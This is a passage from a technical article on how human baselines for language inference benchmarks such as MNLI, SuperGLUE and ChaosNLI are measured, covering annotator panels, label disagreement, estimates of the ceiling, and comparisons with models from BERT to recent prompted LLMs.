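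The evidence for this is thin, however. The gap between 90.3% and 89.3% is three pairs out of 300, and the gap in unanimity is 16 pairs. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance. Linguists could still be three or four points better, though the results make a large advantage unlikely. Hu and colleagues kept the undergraduates' score as their baseline because the PhDs already knew the task from their research.

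*MSciNLI* (2024), a benchmark for inference between scientific sentences, separates expertise from familiarity more cleanly. Its team hired experts and non-experts who had not helped build the corpus and gave both groups the same training as the annotators who had labelled the test set, so neither group knew its conventions better at the start.

Checking people's expertise is better than relying on their own claims. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" in a sentence is singular or plural. Native-speaking crowdworkers who said they were experts in English scored 68.5%, and those who didn't scored 69.0%. A group of local students, who spoke English as a second language, scored 80.8%. A baseline from either crowdworker group would therefore have been about 12 points lower than one from the students. The recruitment platform may not have made clear that "expertise"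 meant linguistics, and some crowdworkers may not have been paying attention.

### How much practice they get

Practice usually raises people's scores because it teaches them the benchmark's conventions. After very little practice, the test measures how ordinary readers understand the instructions, while after a lot of practice it measures how well people can learn one corpus. Either is a valid baseline, but researchers need to state which one they are reporting.

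Published tests of inference and related tasks mostly give people between 15 and 50 examples. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian corpus, showed its three testers 15 labelled pairs. *CLUE* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020), a Chinese counterpart of GLUE, had annotators label 30 to 50 items, compare their answers with the gold labels and discuss their mistakes until they felt confident. Discussion probably improves each person's answers, but it also makes their remaining errors more alike, and a vote can't remove errors that people share.

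Practice examples can also be used to screen workers, though the screening so far has been weak. Nangia and Bowman set a threshold of 65% on 20 practice examples. Someone guessing at random among the three labels would get at least 13 right only about 0.4% of the time, so the threshold should keep guessers out. But workers could press a button to see the correct answers and then change their own. Nangia and Bowman knew this and meant the threshold only to encourage a reasonable effort.

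*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) used a stricter rule, admitting only workers who scored at or above the median on practice examples. But workers could qualify after as few as five examples. A person who is right 80% of the time gets all five right 33% of the time and three or fewer right 26% of the time, which means much of the selection was luck.

### How many people vote on each item

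One vote per item measures individual performance, while the combined vote of a larger panel gets closer to the ceiling. In the 60/40 mixture, whose ceiling is 93.5%, panels of three, five and nine score 87.5%, 89.1% and 90.8% against the gold labels. Five is a reasonable panel size for SNLI and MNLI because their gold labels also came from five votes per item, but it is otherwise arbitrary.

*CLUE* is one of the few benchmarks to publish each annotator's score as well as the score of their majority vote. Three annotators labelled the same 100 items in each task.

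| Task | Each annotator | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (15 options) | 57, 66, 73 | 65.3 | 71 |
| Do two customer questions match? | 83, 81, 76 | 80.0 | 81 |
| Are these a paper's keywords? | 93, 80, 67 | 80.0 | 84 |
| App category (119 options) | 54, 80, 50 | 61.3 | 66 |
| What does the pronoun refer to? | 94, 97, 95 | 95.3 | 98 |

The three annotators' majority vote scored one to six points above their average on every task, but below the best single annotator on four of the five. On app categories, the second annotator scored 80 and the vote scored 66, because the other two annotators could outvote the second. A leaderboard that lists only the vote's score would omit the second annotator's higher one.

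The simplest remedy is to publish accuracy both for individuals and after voting, since the same labels yield both. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a Slovene test of whether readers grasp implied meaning, reports the accuracy of individual raters and of six complete "sets" of answers, both about 85%. The two figures should match, because each set contains one person's answer to each question and so gains nothing from voting.

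### How many items they answer

A human score on a sample of items is uncertain because another sample would have been slightly harder or easier. For a score *p* on *n* random items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At 92% accuracy on 500 items, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) = 0.024, or 2.4 points either way. Nangia and Bowman report 500 examples per task but don't specify whether these are split between the two halves of MNLI. If so, each half has about 250 pairs and a margin of about 3.4 points.

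The table compares five tests of people on inference. The diagnostic set contains pairs that experts wrote for GLUE to probe particular language features, and Wang and colleagues reused it in SuperGLUE. The last row comes from *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023), which tested people on deliberately simple pairs.

| Test | Votes per item | Items | Panel score | Margin (points) |
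|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 5 | 500 | 92.0% | ±2.4 |
| RTE | 5 | 500 | 93.6% | ±2.1 |
| OCNLI, undergraduates | 5 | 300 | 90.3% | ±3.3 |
| SuperGLUE diagnostic set | 5 | 100 | 88% | ±6.4 |
| Simple inferences | 3 | 1,100 | 97.6% | ±0.9 |

Cost is a weak reason to use a small sample. In the study of simple inferences, each label took about 22 seconds. At that speed and $17 an hour, the 2,500 labels for a 500-item test cost about $260, before the platform's fees. A margin of error of one point at 92% needs about 2,800 items, or 14,000 labels, which would cost about $1,450. MNLI's pairs are longer and would take more time, but even three times that price would be small for a benchmark that hundreds of teams will use.

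The same 2,500 labels could cover 833 items with three votes each instead of 500 with five. This would shrink the margin of error from 2.4 to 1.8 points but lower the panel's expected score by 1.6 points in the 60/40 mixture, so five votes per item is better for estimating the ceiling.

The formula also leaves out the chance variation from which people are tested. *IndoNLI*'s three testers labelled a sample of 1,100 test items, so the margin of error from sampling items is small, but a different three people might have scored quite differently. The app-category scores of 54, 80 and 50 show how large that effect can be, and testing more items wouldn't reduce it.

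### The case against SuperGLUE's human scores

Declerck and colleagues argue that SuperGLUE's human scores are too unreliable to support claims of superhuman performance. They believe the test conditions favor machines over people, though some of their objections are stronger than others.

They object most to the fact that people and systems took different tests. On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only a sample of the items, and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, that sample was 3% of the test set. The real problem is that most of the samples contained only 100 items. Their share of the test set matters less, because a random sample of 500 is about equally informative whether the full set has 3,000 items or 300,000. The human score on BoolQ is 89.0%, with a margin of about six points, so we can't conclude that the best system in their table, which scored 92.4%,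 beat people. On another task, the panel got all 100 items right, which would happen about one time in twenty if people's true accuracy were 97%.

Declerck and colleagues also blame poor pay. Workers on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour, and the pay for another, MultiRC, is unknown. They suggest that pay might explain why people made errors on 18.2% of MultiRC. They get that figure by subtracting the human score of 81.8 from 100, but the score is an F1, not an accuracy. Their own examples also suggest that bad labels could explain some of the errors. For one MultiRC question, the gold labels mark "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a worker who gives both the same answer will get one wrong at any wage. Low pay may well have done harm, but comparing different tasks can't separate its effect from that of bad labels.

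The complaint about bad labels is better supported. In RTE, they dispute a pair whose premise is that most Pacific countries have very few women in parliament and whose hypothesis is that women are poorly represented in parliament. The gold label is entailment, although the premise concerns only one region. At a conference in Copenhagen, they asked 25 people to judge six items from SuperGLUE's word-sense task, and most participants disagreed with the gold label on three of them. We can't tell from six selected items how common such labels are, but a fresh panel would lose points on each one. A system trained on the same corpus may have learned to reproduce them.

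Their use of Nangia and Bowman's unanimous subset is less convincing. They point out that systems did worse on this subset than on the full test set for some tasks, and suggest that the systems had learned quirks of the data. The clearest case is WNLI, where BERT fell from 65.1% to 59.3%. But no system on the leaderboard at the time could beat always guessing WNLI's most common label, which scores 65.1%, so the drop probably only means that this label was rarer in the subset.

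Declerck and colleagues don't discuss some ways in which SuperGLUE's conditions favoured people. Most of its human scores come from the votes of five people, while each system answered alone. One of its inference tasks, CommitmentBank, kept only examples on which annotators had agreed more than 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues also used human scores to choose the tasks. They dropped one in which workers judged whether two sentences with scrambled wording were paraphrases, because people scored 84% and BERT 91.9%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have been at fault. Choosing tasks this way means the benchmark will show people in the lead when it launches, whether or not systems were really better at the discarded tasks.

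Researchers can fix the sample sizes, the pay and the missing participant details. Declerck and colleagues also recommend publishing every individual label, which would let anyone recalculate the score using another rule. Equal training for people and models is harder to define. BERT trained on 500 MNLI pairs scored about 62%, 30 points below people who had seen 20 pairs, but those people had also been reading English for years. Current models can at least do the task from the same instructions and examples as the human panel, which removes the largest difference in the comparison between BERT and people.

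### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Newer guidance also recommends matching the conditions and describing them in the report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, asks for the human score with a measure of its uncertainty, the time and resources people had, their pay, and any important differences from the model's test. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has a similar checklist that covers which humans took the test, under which conditions, and the comparison's remaining limitations.

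In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human score, and about 28 others had one but didn't say how many people took part. The team then tested 153 people on 960 questions and found that viewing conditions affected their scores. People who saw the question first and looked at the image for as long as they wanted scored 81.0%, while people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before seeing the question scored 66.9%. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those with unlimited time. Inference tests have no equivalent of an 80-millisecond glimpse, so human scores on them are unlikely to vary this much, but time limits and fatigue could have a smaller effect.

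The guidance differs on whom to test and which of their scores to use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends finding the percentage of people in a representative sample that a system outperforms, rather than using the sample's highest score, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose research experiments, instead uses the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. Its team hired 24 experienced researchers, paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and gave them the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI. At least two researchers attempted each task. Taking the best of their attempts sets a demanding standard, but the result partly reflects luck.

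Ranking a model among individual people on natural language inference would require much longer tests than most volunteers get. The Slovene study gave each person 50 questions. Even if everyone's true accuracy were 85%, their scores would have a standard deviation of five percentage points, so a model's rank among them would depend largely on chance.

### Signs of a bad baseline

A reader can often spot a weak human score without seeing the data:

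- The report doesn't give the number of people, the number of items, or the rule for combining answers.
- The human score is perfect, or a few points from a model's, and comes from about 100 items.
- The people tested had helped to write or label the corpus, or the "human" is one of the annotators whose answers also served as the key. The first version of SQuAD, a reading test, scored one worker's answer against the others' in this way.
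- A panel of five scores lower than one annotator does when compared with the rest of the original voters, which is about 84% on MNLI. Either the new people were careless, or they had learned a different rule, or something had happened to the text, as with the Chinese translation of XNLI.
- People agree unanimously and still lose to a trained model. On the Quora questions where all five workers gave the same answer, they were right 89.4% of the time and BERT 92.5%, which suggests that the labels follow a rule the workers never learned.

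## Collecting many labels per example

Nangia and Bowman used a panel of annotators to estimate that MNLI's achievable ceiling is between 92.4% and 96.2%. Narrowing that range requires knowing how a large group of people would split on individual pairs, and five votes per pair are too few to show this. With 50 or 100 votes, the population majority label is usually clear, and researchers can count how often the gold label differs from it.

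### Does disagreement fade with more annotators?

Extra labels are only worth collecting if some disagreement reflects more than error. If it were all error, each pair would have one right answer, and the ratings would form a single peak around it no matter how many were collected.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on pairs from several inference datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. They asked about 50 people to rate each pair and collected roughly 19,840 ratings in all. Each person moved a slider between definitely false and definitely true instead of picking one of three labels. For each pair, they fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted the rest. They held ratings back because a mixture always matches the ratings it was fitted to at least as well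 as a single curve does.

On about a fifth of the pairs, a second bell curve carried substantial weight, so raters had split into two groups. Disagreement also persisted when raters saw more or less of the surrounding text. Raters disagreed on the other four-fifths too, since a single wide curve also reflects differing judgments. But slider ratings can't be scored against SNLI's gold labels without deciding where "neutral" ends and "entailment" begins, and people disagree about that boundary. Measuring the human ceiling therefore requires many votes per pair on the original three labels.

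### ChaosNLI

Nie and colleagues built a dataset, ChaosNLI, with 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs, 1,514 from SNLI's development set and 1,599 from the matched half of MNLI's. These are the pairs on which exactly three of the five original votes agreed. Workers decided whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, with instructions to pick the best category when they were unsure. A third part of the dataset covers a different task, choosing the likelier of two explanations.

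Quality control was difficult because majority voting, or rejecting workers who disagree with the others, would have removed the minority opinions that the project wanted to record. Nie and colleagues therefore tested workers only on pairs that leave little room for disagreement. They took pairs from the training sets, collected 50 labels for each, and kept those on which more than 95% of people had chosen the same label. They used these near-unanimous pairs in three ways:

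1. **Entry test.** A worker had to get five easy pairs right, and 39.9% of applicants failed.
2. **Training.** The worker then labelled 10 to 12 more pairs and saw the correct label after each mistake. Anyone below 75% could not continue.
3. **Hidden checks.** During the real work, each pair had a 10% chance of being a check. The team blocked workers who fell below 75% on the checks or missed four in a row.

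The team blocked a further 14.1% of workers during training or the hidden checks. Those who remained gave an average of about 92 labels each, compared with about 7,600 for each of SNLI's 30 trusted workers, so no single person's reading habits could affect the results much.

Someone who guesses passes the entry test only 0.4% of the time. But a worker who is right 92% of the time fails it 34% of the time, so some of the rejected applicants were probably as careful as those who passed.

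Workers' accuracy on the check pairs, which were chosen for being clear, rose with practice and levelled off at about 92%. Nie and colleagues call this comparable to the accuracy of Nangia and Bowman's five-person panel, but the panel answered ordinary test pairs. On MNLI pairs where the panel was unanimous, it scored about 99%.

The 92% is more useful as an estimate of noise. If screened workers miss 8% of near-unanimous pairs, a pair on which every careful reader agrees could still show a 92–8 split in ChaosNLI, so a minority of seven or eight votes is weak evidence that the pair has a second reading. Some of the 8% may be real disagreement, because pairs picked for near-unanimity among one group of 50 tend to be slightly less unanimous among another group.

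### How many gold labels changed

The new majority differed from the gold label on a quarter of the SNLI pairs and almost a third of the MNLI pairs.

| | SNLI | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs relabelled | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| New majority differs from the gold label | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| The same pairs, as a share of the 10,000 development pairs | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Entailment majorities, old → new | 486 → 421 | 513 → 741 |
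| Neutral majorities, old → new | 677 → 813 | 721 → 583 |
| Contradiction majorities, old → new | 351 → 280 | 365 → 275 |

One of the reversed pairs is the example of the woman wearing headphones. Three of the five original annotators accepted that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new votes were for neutral. Neutral is easy to defend because the headphones could be playing a podcast or nothing at all. Annotator mistakes alone could explain the seven entailment votes.

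A few reversals this lopsided are likely because of how ChaosNLI selects its examples. Suppose 7% of people would choose entailment for a pair, and its author voted for entailment because they had been asked to write one. Then exactly two of the four validators would agree with the author about 2.5% of the time. That is rare for any one pair, but the development set has thousands of pairs, and ChaosNLI collects the ones where it happened.

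The new majority label differs from the gold label on 378 of the 9,842 SNLI pairs that have a gold label (3.8%) and on 508 of the 9,815 such MNLI pairs (5.2%). A person who always gave the new majority label would therefore score at most 96.2% on SNLI and 94.8% on MNLI.

These are upper bounds because they assume that the gold label is the population majority label on every pair that ChaosNLI left out. That is probably false, since a 4–1 vote can also miss the majority label and about a quarter of each corpus split 4–1. The assumption is safer for unanimous pairs. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original votes agreed. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 bit when people divide evenly between two labels. The average was 0.31 bits, equivalent to a 94–6 split, compared with 0.80 bits for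 ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs, equivalent to about 76–24.

The reversals also test the two mixtures that fit the original vote splits. The 60/40 mixture predicts that 29% of three-vote pairs reverse, and the 72/28 mixture predicts 37%. The observed rates of 25.0% and 31.8% are both closer to the 60/40 prediction. The 60/40 mixture also implies that gold labels contradict the population majority on another 1.2% of pairs, almost all of them 4–1 splits. Subtracting this 1.2% gives a best guess for the ceiling of about 95% on SNLI and between 93% and 94% on MNLI, within the range from the panel.

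Some reversals may have causes other than chance variation among five annotators. The new majorities shifted towards neutral on SNLI and towards entailment on MNLI. Nie and colleagues suggest that MNLI's mix of genres may explain its shift but leave the question open. If the two groups of annotators applied different rules, a system that had learned the original group's rules could score above these limits.

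### A second crowd of 100

To test how stable the new majorities were, Nie and colleagues drew 200 pairs at random from each set and collected 100 more labels per pair from people who had not worked on the first round.

| The second crowd's majority matched | SNLI | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|
| the original gold label | 77.5% | 66% |
| the first crowd's majority | 94% | 86% |

The first row agrees with the reversal rates, which imply scores of 75.0% and 68.2%. With 200 pairs, the margins of error are about six or seven points. Even the pooled judgement of 100 people counts as wrong on a quarter to a third of the disputed pairs. The same crowd would score far higher on the whole benchmark.

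The second row shows that 100 votes don't always identify the majority label. On a pair that divides the population 55 to 45, a crowd of 100 backs the less popular label about 16% of the time. Some pairs are closer still. The first crowd split exactly 50–50 between entailment and neutral on a pair whose premise says that a person is gliding with a huge parachute as the sun rises, and whose hypothesis says that the person is falling to safety. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, counted 28 ties for first place among the 3,113 pairs.

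This instability hardly affects the ceiling. When a pair's two leading labels are nearly tied, each is about equally likely to be the gold label, so whichever one a person picks will match it about half the time.

### From label shares to a ceiling

Counting reversals gives the ceiling for one fixed set of gold labels. The label shares can also predict the ceiling for a benchmark that nobody has labelled yet. If the gold label for a pair will be one random person's label, the best expected score is the largest share. If the gold label will be the majority of five labels, the best expected score is the probability that the most popular label gets at least three votes, divided by the probability that some label does. The table applies both rules to four ChaosNLI pairs, ignoring the small uncertainty in the shares.

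| Hypothesis | Shares of 100 labels | Best score, key from one vote | Best score, key from five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is listening to music | 93 / 7 | 93% | 99.7% |
| The men didn't appreciate the blonde woman's figure | 56 / 44 | 56% | 61% |
| The person is falling to safety | 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Some tourist offices are very unhelpful | 49 / 26 / 25 | 49% | 69% |

The premise of the last pair says that tourist offices can be very helpful. People split among the three labels, so about 30% of the time no label would get three of five votes and the pair would drop out of the benchmark. The 69% applies to the remaining cases.

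Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, turned the one-vote rule into a general method for tasks with two labels. The method estimates the lowest possible error rate, or Bayes error, by averaging the smaller of the two label shares over all items. It needs only these shares, not a trained model or the items themselves. Ishida and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average when the shares are exact.

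As with single-annotator agreement, a small sample of votes tends to overstate the leading label's share, so the estimated error is too low and the estimated ceiling too high. The table shows the average estimate for pairs with two plausible labels.

| True split | True lowest error | Estimate from 5 votes | From 10 votes | From 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50% | 31.3% | 37.7% | 46.0% |
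| 60–40 | 40% | 29.8% | 35.3% | 39.9% |
| 90–10 | 10% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved that the bias always runs in this direction. It shrinks in proportion to the number of votes on clear items, but only in proportion to the square root of that number on nearly even ones. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with about 50 labels each, they showed that the estimated error could be at most 0.28 percentage points too low, whereas an earlier bound had allowed 56 points. That result depends on almost all the photographs being clear, so it doesn't justify assuming the same precision for ChaosNLI's disputed pairs.

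The bias disappears if the majority label is known, because the average share of the other label is then an unbiased estimate. Nobody knows the majority label for certain, but a partial solution is to split the votes, using half to pick the label and the other half to measure its share. On a 60–40 pair with ten votes, using all ten both to pick and to measure gives an average best score of 64.7%. Picking with five and measuring with the other five gives 53.7%, because the first five sometimes pick the wrong label. The true value, 60%, lies between these averages, so reporting both figures gives a range.

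Inoshita uses a similar split between annotators for the emotion labels. The raw vote shares give the lower estimate of the unavoidable error, and a method designed for very small samples gives the upper one. A third estimator learns from all the texts which kinds of split are common and adjusts each text's shares accordingly. Depending on the estimator, the estimated share of one emotion classifier's errors that were unavoidable was between 38% and 103%. A value above 100% is impossible because a classifier can't make fewer errors than the minimum.

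Inoshita also estimates how often annotators answer at random and removes that share of the disagreement. This lowers the smallest estimate of the unavoidable error from 25.8% to 19.7%. With 100 labels per pair instead of about three, the choice of estimator matters much less, but random answers still need attention, since about 8% of ChaosNLI's labels may be slips.

### A ceiling belongs to one labelling set-up

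Collecting more labels doesn't help if the new annotators do a different task from the original ones. Ishida and colleagues found an image classifier whose error on CIFAR-10 was below their estimate of the lowest possible error. This was probably because the new annotators saw shrunken photographs, which were harder to recognize, so their labels were less certain than the originals. Ishida and colleagues had first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test images, but a fresh test set didn't explain the gap. When they scored the classifier against labels drawn at random from the new annotators, its error was about the same as the estimated minimum or slightly higher.

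ChaosNLI could have the same problem. SNLI's original workers assumed that both sentences described the same photo, but the published summary of ChaosNLI's instructions doesn't mention a photo. Annotators who don't make that assumption will choose neutral more often, which may explain part of the shift towards neutral on SNLI.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) took 225 SNLI pairs whose gold label was neutral and had the same five people judge each hypothesis twice, first against the caption and later against the photo the caption described. A photo contains details that a caption leaves out, so it might be expected to reduce disagreement.

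Disagreement fell on 63 pairs and rose on 85 when annotators saw the photo. Average entropy rose from 0.47 to 0.54, which could be due to chance. The majority label changed on 51.1% of the pairs. That figure overstates how often a photo would change the label across SNLI, because Riedler and colleagues chose equal numbers of pairs that earlier annotators had labeled entailment, neutral and contradiction after seeing the photo.

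The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Their ratings averaged 4.67 on caption pairs where they split 3–2 and 5.39 on unanimous pairs. People on both sides of a split were usually fairly sure of their labels, so guessing is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

### Predicting the shares themselves

Nie and colleagues argue that on disputed pairs a system should predict how people divide, instead of a single label. This needs a measure of the distance between two sets of shares. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

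KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where *p* holds the human shares and *q* the predicted ones. It is infinite if the prediction gives no chance to a label that someone chose, and it changes if *p* and *q* swap places. Nie and colleagues preferred the Jensen–Shannon distance, which avoids both problems by comparing each set with their average *m*:

JSD(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

The distance is 0 when the label shares are identical. Its maximum is 0.83 with natural logarithms, which Nie and colleagues appear to have used for their figures. On the headphones pair, the distance between the five original votes (60% entailment, 40% neutral) and the new crowd's shares is 0.42.

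The two crowds of 100 were on average 0.061 apart on the SNLI pairs and 0.070 apart on the MNLI pairs. A prediction that gives each label one third is 0.383 and 0.302 away from the first crowd, respectively. A system could achieve a smaller distance than 0.061 or 0.070, for the same reason that it could exceed the 89% accuracy that people treat as the maximum.

Two random crowds of *n* people from one population will differ a little by chance. If *k* labels each get a substantial share of the votes, the squared distance between the crowds averages about (*k* − 1) / 4*n*. For crowds of 100, the average distance is about 0.063 with three such labels and 0.040 with two. Most of the distance between the two ChaosNLI crowds is therefore sampling noise, so their underlying opinions were nearly the same, which is good evidence that the shares are reproducible. If a system predicted the population's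 exact shares, its distance from a crowd would come from that crowd's sampling noise alone, which halves the squared distance. With three such labels, it would be about 0.044 from a crowd of 100, closer than a second human crowd.

### How many labels are enough

The number of labels needed depends on what they are for. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* by training a language model on ChaosNLI pairs, with label shares computed from 3 to 100 labels per pair. Training on shares from all 100 labels worked better than training on the majority label alone, and the table shows how much of that benefit smaller numbers of labels achieved.

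| Labels per pair | Matching the human shares (KL) | Ranking pairs by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL depends mostly on the largest share, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Ranking pairs by disagreement also depends on the smaller shares, so it takes more votes.

Kohli's results are about training, where errors on individual pairs partly average out over the 2,179 pairs the model learns from. Estimating the label distribution of a single pair takes more labels. When Kohli calculated each pair's entropy from 3, 10 and 20 labels, the correlations with the entropy from all 100 labels were 0.44, 0.74 and 0.85. These correlations are slightly inflated because the smaller samples are part of the 100. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2017), in *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*,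 used a larger reference of 1,000 labels for each of 180 SNLI pairs. They added workers one at a time and found that the average KL divergence between the sample's label distribution and the full crowd's was very low after 15 or 20 labels.

Finding the majority label takes more votes when annotators are more evenly split. If annotators overall split 60–40 on a pair, the majority of five votes is the wrong label 32% of the time, compared with 17% for 21 votes and about 2% for 100 votes.

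ChaosNLI's workers earned up to $0.50 for ten labels, so 100 labels cost about $5 per pair before the platform's fees. At that price, 100 labels for each of SNLI's 9,824 test pairs would cost about $49,000. The median worker spent 10.1 seconds on an SNLI pair, so 100 labels take about 17 minutes of work, a little less than the four VariErr linguists spent on each pair.

Labelling a sample is much cheaper. With $2,500, a team could collect 100 labels for each of 500 random pairs and measure a ceiling near 95% to within 1.9 points. The same money would buy 21 labels for each of about 2,400 pairs and cut the margin to 0.9 points. But the majority among 21 labels sometimes differs from the true majority, which makes the estimate about 0.7 points too low in the 60/40 mixture. The two designs are therefore closer in accuracy than their margins suggest. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*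 (2026) notes that the best allocation depends on the aim, and that under some assumptions a large budget is better spent on more items than on relabelling the same ones.

### The limits of a disputed sample

ChaosNLI covers pairs on which annotators had already disagreed, so a pattern found there may not hold elsewhere. Choi tested whether people disagree more when the hypothesis contains words such as "not", "few", "most" or "only", which change the inferences a sentence supports. In ChaosNLI, these hypotheses had somewhat higher entropy. Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither group tends to score higher, was −0.284, though errors in the program that found the words could account for some of the difference.

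In *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026), Choi wrote down the prediction and then repeated the test on the full SNLI and MNLI development sets. The prediction failed. In all seven comparisons, hypotheses with these words had slightly more agreement, and the largest difference was 0.059, too small to matter by the standard Choi had set in advance. The two studies measure disagreement differently, one with 100 labels and the other with the original five votes, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. But a coarser measure would normally shrink a difference, not reverse it, so the original pattern more likely came from looking only at three-vote pairs.

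Any average computed from ChaosNLI also covers only the most disputed part of each development set, roughly a sixth of it. Its typical entropy, its reversal rates and its 66% match between a crowd and the gold labels therefore can't be used as estimates for the whole benchmark.

ChaosNLI makes the missing part cheaper to measure because its labels already cover the three-vote pairs. The pilot suggests that the unanimous pairs rarely reverse, which leaves mainly the 4–1 pairs. Collecting 100 labels for each of 300 random 4–1 pairs would cost about $1,500. If about 5% of them reversed, as the 60/40 mixture predicts, the margin of error would be 2.5 points on that rate but only 0.6 points on the ceiling for the whole benchmark, because a quarter of the pairs split 4–1.

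## Comparing a model with the human estimate

Estimates of human performance on MNLI range from about 84% for one new annotator to 93% or 94% for the achievable ceiling. A model can score above one estimate and below another, so a claim that it outperforms people depends on which estimate its developers chose.

### MNLI from BERT to T5

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists the published scores of models trained on MNLI. The smaller version of BERT scored 84.6% and the larger one 86.7%. Among BERT's successors, ERNIE 2.0 scored 88.7%, RoBERTa 90.2% and DeBERTa 91.1%. Hu and colleagues report that T5, a 2019 model that writes its answer as text instead of choosing a category, scored 92.1% on the matched half and 91.9% on the mismatched half.

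| Human figure for MNLI | Score | First of these models to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, own vote left out | about 84% | BERT, smaller version (84.6%) |
| Single-annotator agreement | 88.7% | ERNIE 2.0 (88.7%) |
| Fresh panel of five, matched half | 92.0% | T5 (92.1%) |
| Fresh panel of five, mismatched half | 92.8% | none (T5: 91.9%) |
| Achievable ceiling, best guess | 93–94% | none |

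T5 scores more than three points above the agreement figure but about the same as the panel. The panel's margin of error is at least 2.4 points, so T5's 0.1-point lead on one half and 0.9-point deficit on the other are both within it. Dikaios and colleagues write that models like BERT and DeBERTa often approach or surpass human-level accuracy. On MNLI, those models surpass only the first two figures in the table.

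The first row is the right comparison for deciding whether a model could replace one crowdworker, and the last row for judging how much room for improvement remains on the benchmark. Own-vote bias makes the 88.7% figure unsuitable for both.

Letting several models vote would do little to offset the panel's apparent advantage of having five votes per pair to T5's one. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 32 language models labelled the ChaosNLI pairs. Their pooled votes came about as close to the human label shares as the votes of 2.3 randomly chosen people would on the MNLI pairs, and 3.8 on the SNLI pairs. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of such models would match only 2.4 and 4.0 people, because they tend to make the same errors.

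### The newest scores

Most new results come from language models that answer a prompt without training on the benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, gave eight such models a short instruction and no examples, and compared them with RoBERTa models trained for the task. Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, while the others answered directly. The last column averages the three rounds of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose writers had to fool an existing model.

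| Model | Set-up | MNLI matched | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | prompted | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | prompted | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | prompted | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| RoBERTa | trained | 87.8% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | prompted | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | prompted | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | prompted, with reasoning | 71.8% | 77.9% |
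| Muse Glimmer 30B | prompted | 67.2% | 55.6% |

The list includes older models and only one that reasons first, so it doesn't show the best that 2026 systems can do.

A prompted model has instructions but has not been trained on the corpus's labelling habits, so the fairest human comparison is one new annotator, who scores about 84% on MNLI. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 3 fall a little short of that. So do the small models that Dikaios and colleagues tested, the best of which, Gemma 2 and Phi-4 Mini, scored 81% with 15 examples in the prompt. A model trained on the corpus should be compared with the ceiling instead, because it has had ample opportunity to learn which labels the annotators tend to choose.

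Qwen3.8 and the two OLMo models beat one annotator by about five points, but they may have trained on more benchmark data than it appears. OLMo 3 7B is small, yet it scored slightly higher than a RoBERTa trained on all of MNLI's training pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the training data of OLMo's previous version and found only 1–4% of the benchmarks' long hypotheses, though their search would miss copies in another format. If OLMo trained on labelled MNLI pairs, the ceiling should apply to it too.

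The lowest MNLI scores don't show that those models are worse at inference than a crowdworker. Grok 4.7 has the second-lowest MNLI score but the highest ANLI score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 52% of MNLI pairs, although each label is correct for only about a third. A strong preference for one label also lowers Muse Glimmer's score.

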